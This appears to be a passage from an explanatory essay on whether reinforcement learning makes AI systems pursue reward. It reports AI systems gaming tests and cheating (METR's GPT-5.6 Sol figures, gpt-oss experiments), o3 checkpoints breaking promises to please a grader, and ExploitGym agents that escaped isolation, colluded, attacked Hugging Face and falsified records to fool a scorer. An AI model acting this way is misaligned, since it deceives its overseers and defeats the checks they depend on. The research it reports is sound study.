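Here $\pi_\theta(a\mid h)$ is the probability that the network gave the action, $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction of change that raises it fastest, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The reward $r$ only scales the step, so the network doesn't need to receive it as an input or represent it.

Turner's example is a robot that earns reward for putting trash in a bin. Its network is processing trash and bins as it does this, so the update strengthens the computations that recognized the trash and steered the robot to the bin. The robot may later learn that a person delivers the reward by pressing a button. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because training has never strengthened a decision it made to get reward. It may even avoid the button, since it can foresee that pressing it would change its goals and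 leave trash on the floor. Hibbard gave the same reason for avoiding methamphetamine.

Training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this needn't make them seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training favours an agent that seeks red objects as much as one that seeks reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their aim. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward, but Turner argues that their conditions don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

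How much this last point matters depends on the length of training. Suppose an untrained ward robot mutes the alarm once in 10,000 actions, and training doesn't affect that rate until the first muting. The robot has a 90% chance of taking 1,000 actions without muting the alarm, so a short training run would probably never reinforce muting. Over 100,000 actions, that chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. In a long training run, the robot will therefore almost certainly mute the alarm, and training will reinforce it, although the robot might learn only to press that button and not to seek reward in general.

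### Why a capable system might still aim at reward

Cohen and colleagues' argument about the world and the number applies to agents that plan by predicting reward. Turner accepts that such an agent would take over its reward channel, but he doubts that real training produces one.

The breadth of modern training is one reason to think a system might pursue reward itself. Suppose a system practises 50 kinds of task equally often over 10,000 attempts. A habit that helps with only one kind can be reinforced about 200 times, while a tendency to work out what earns reward and then do it can be reinforced on every attempt. Turner raises this possibility himself, but replies that broad training equally favours agents that simply do the rewarded activities. He also expects that intelligent agents may care about reward as a secondary goal.

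Language models also learn about rewards and tests from their pretraining text, before reinforcement learning begins. A model can therefore reason about what its grader (the automated process that scores its output) is likely to check, and training will strengthen that reasoning if it leads to a higher score. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed how starting from a pretrained language model would change his argument, so the argument only partly covers present systems.

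### Breaking the link after training

While the alarm works and the robot can't mute it, the three possible robots behave identically. They behave differently once someone breaks the link between the alarm and the patient's condition, or gives the robot a new way to silence the alarm.

| Situation | Habit of treating when the alarm sounds | Goal of a quiet alarm | Goal of a comfortable patient |
|---|---|---|---|
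| The alarm works and sounds, as in training | Treats | Treats | Treats |
| The alarm sounds, and the robot can now mute it | Treats | Mutes the alarm | Treats |
| The alarm is broken and silent, and the patient groans | Waits | Waits | Treats |

A designer needs both tests to distinguish the habit, the intended goal and the goal of quiet. The habit looks the same as the intended goal in the mute button test, and the same as the goal of quiet in the broken alarm test.

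In early experiments, trained systems mostly learned habits. In 2017, Christiano and co-authors used human ratings to train a simulated hand to grasp a ball, but it learned to hover in front of the ball instead because that earned good ratings. The ratings could have reinforced that position without the hand's network representing the raters or their approval.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) reports a cleaner test. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it crosses a level from left to right while avoiding enemies. The only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin, which during training was always next to the wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. The coin was still the only source of reward, so the agent had passed up both the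 signal and the goal its designers intended. It had learned to pursue something that had accompanied both in training, which is consistent with Turner's argument.

Success rates alone can hide this. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained the same way still got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the trained agent may have collected most of its coins in passing.

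More varied training can correct the mistake. Shah and co-authors repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere in the level. This training taught the agent to distinguish the coin from the wall, but couldn't teach it to distinguish the coin from the reward, because every coin it collected in training also brought the reward.

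### High scores without the intended work

Recent language models often find ways to score well without doing the intended task. In June 2026, the AI evaluation organization METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy prohibited by the task's rules. The model cheated so often that the estimate depended mainly on how METR treated those attempts.

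| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and it believes the wording of tasks and prompts can affect that rate.

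The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours shows how much a score can differ from the ability it is supposed to measure, but it doesn't show that the score was the model's goal. A model might special-case a test because training reinforced that trick, because it took passing the test to be the task, or because it was trying to satisfy whatever would grade it. All three produce the same program and the same score. Good behaviour is equally ambiguous, since a model that pursues the grader's approval will do honest work whenever it expects the grader to reward honest work.

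How far a trick spreads is some evidence of which explanation is right. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open OpenAI model, on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. They then gave it new problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that it could pass only by cheating. Its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on a set of short programming problems. The rate rose only slightly on a second set, made from repairs to real software, and on written tasks with flawed marking schemes, such as a thank-you note scored by how often it used certain phrases.

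This uneven spread looks more like a set of learned tricks than a new general goal. However, the model already cheated often on the written tasks, so it had less room to change there. Khursheed and colleagues trained versions of the model to follow written principles, including a rule against gaming evaluations. These versions still learned to cheat on the coding problems, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following the principles. They continued to cheat less than the original model on the written tasks, which were unlike the coding tasks used in training.

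### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A more direct test is to change what a model believes its grader rewards and see whether its behaviour changes too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this by training models on invented articles, memos and textbooks. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt would be less reliable, because models can recognize such a prompt as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

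The documents also have to set the grader against somebody else. If a model learned only that the grader prefers one coding style, it might adopt the style because it inferred that users prefer it too. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. The first copy's documents said that the grader preferred a certain style and that another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If $p_1$ is how often the first copy uses that style and $p_2$ is how often the second copy does, the measure is

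$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

A positive result means the model follows the grader. If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 20%, the result is 2.8. The logarithm makes styles easier to compare, because a model that already uses a style 95% of the time can increase its use by only five percentage points.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please every time. On three other sets of tasks, it worked for two of the models, but the one trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, which had to overcome an existing lean towards the grader.

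They then studied four checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against every other party. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little, so they hadn't simply become more responsive to authority. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

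Coding style has no moral importance, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete the work only by using it. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards completion and leadership wants honesty | Told that the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants completion | Difference |
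|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it learned anything from the documents, so most of the difference came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. A similar pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report.

This is good evidence that the late checkpoint followed the signal. The checkpoint comes close to meeting Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, because it usually gave up completing the task when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though the documents said the developers wanted the task done. Neither a fixed habit of finishing tasks nor a settled commitment to honesty would explain this.

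The result fits Turner's account of how training works better than his prediction about what it produces. He allowed that reward would strengthen thoughts about reward in an agent that already had them, which is consistent with the growth between the early and late checkpoints. The experiment also can't show that the model values reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether approval is its final aim or a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. But both kinds of model fail a designer when the grader rewards something other than what she wants.

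Training a model to cheat can strengthen this tendency even in choices unrelated to the cheating. When gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model, chose between two ways of writing lists in code, it shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points. A version trained to game its rewards shifted by 86 points. Nobody had taught that version to care how lists look, so a collection of learned cheating tricks is a poor explanation for the larger shift. In the same comparison for Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose from 2 points to only 15, so the strength of the effect seems to depend heavily on the model.

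A model's written reasoning only partly reveals whether it is pursuing the reward signal. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on its Claude Fable 5 model. When researchers suppressed a pattern of internal activity that appears to represent the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. If the pattern does represent the grader, the model was using that representation to earn reward, not just repeating actions that reward had strengthened.

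These studies do not show how widely the tendency extends. The o3 results come from unreleased checkpoints, mostly on coding tasks, where reinforcement learning has been especially intense. The same model might act on different considerations in ordinary conversation, and safety training might change the result.

### Agents that tried to fool a scorer

In July 2026, an OpenAI evaluation accidentally separated doing the task from earning the score. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. In each task, the agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and return a piece of data as proof. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks cannot be completed this way. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company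 that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. The agents had worked out how to produce the required data without completing their tasks. But they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and reject data obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for ways to make a false solution look genuine.

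The agents were mistaken, because OpenAI wasn't using that check and the data alone would have earned full marks. They were therefore acting on a belief about the scorer, as the late o3 checkpoint did, and it led them away from the easiest way to score. A habit of submitting any matching answer would have worked better.

The investigators used AI systems to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. They found that 97 were interested in gaining access to the scorer or information about it, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. An agent could have several motives. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.

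Some agents also tried to falsify the record they expected the scorer to read, and at least 7% of the transcripts contained small, successful tests of this. This is a form of tampering. As recently as 2021, Everitt and colleagues described serious tampering as beyond the ability of most learning agents.

The agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. The investigators aren't sure why, but they suggest that the agents may have learned this in training, because OpenAI tries not to train on what models write in their reasoning. If so, reward shaped which signals the agents tried to control, as both sides of the dispute would expect.

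Other behaviour is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own score. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments so that the others could learn about the scorer. Several of these agents thought they had little left to lose, and one reasoned that its "own utility" was perhaps "already near zero". But the investigators also found agents sharing discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves, and one OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had received some training in collaboration.

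A reader of an investigator's article from Planned Obsolescence proposed a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete the task and found that influencing the evaluator was useful. This explains their persistence, but it explains less well why they worked on producing false evidence of success while recognizing that the attack was outside their assignment. An agent pursuing the intended goal could have reported that its task was impossible. The explanation works better if the agents had come to treat getting an answer accepted as the task, but then they were pursuing the signal rather than what it stands for.

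The incident can't show how common such behaviour is, because the 1,200 agents were a small part of those that OpenAI launched, and many had found the message board while looking for ways to cheat. About 95% of the agents in the attack were also copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine whether reward had made the scorer a goal or had only strengthened persistence and cooperation.

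A fall in detected cheating would also be hard to interpret, because a model that had learned what its monitors look for could produce the same record as one that had stopped pursuing the score. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because OpenAI had noticed the problem and reported it. METR might become more concerned if future models showed much less of this behaviour, since they may have learned to avoid detection.
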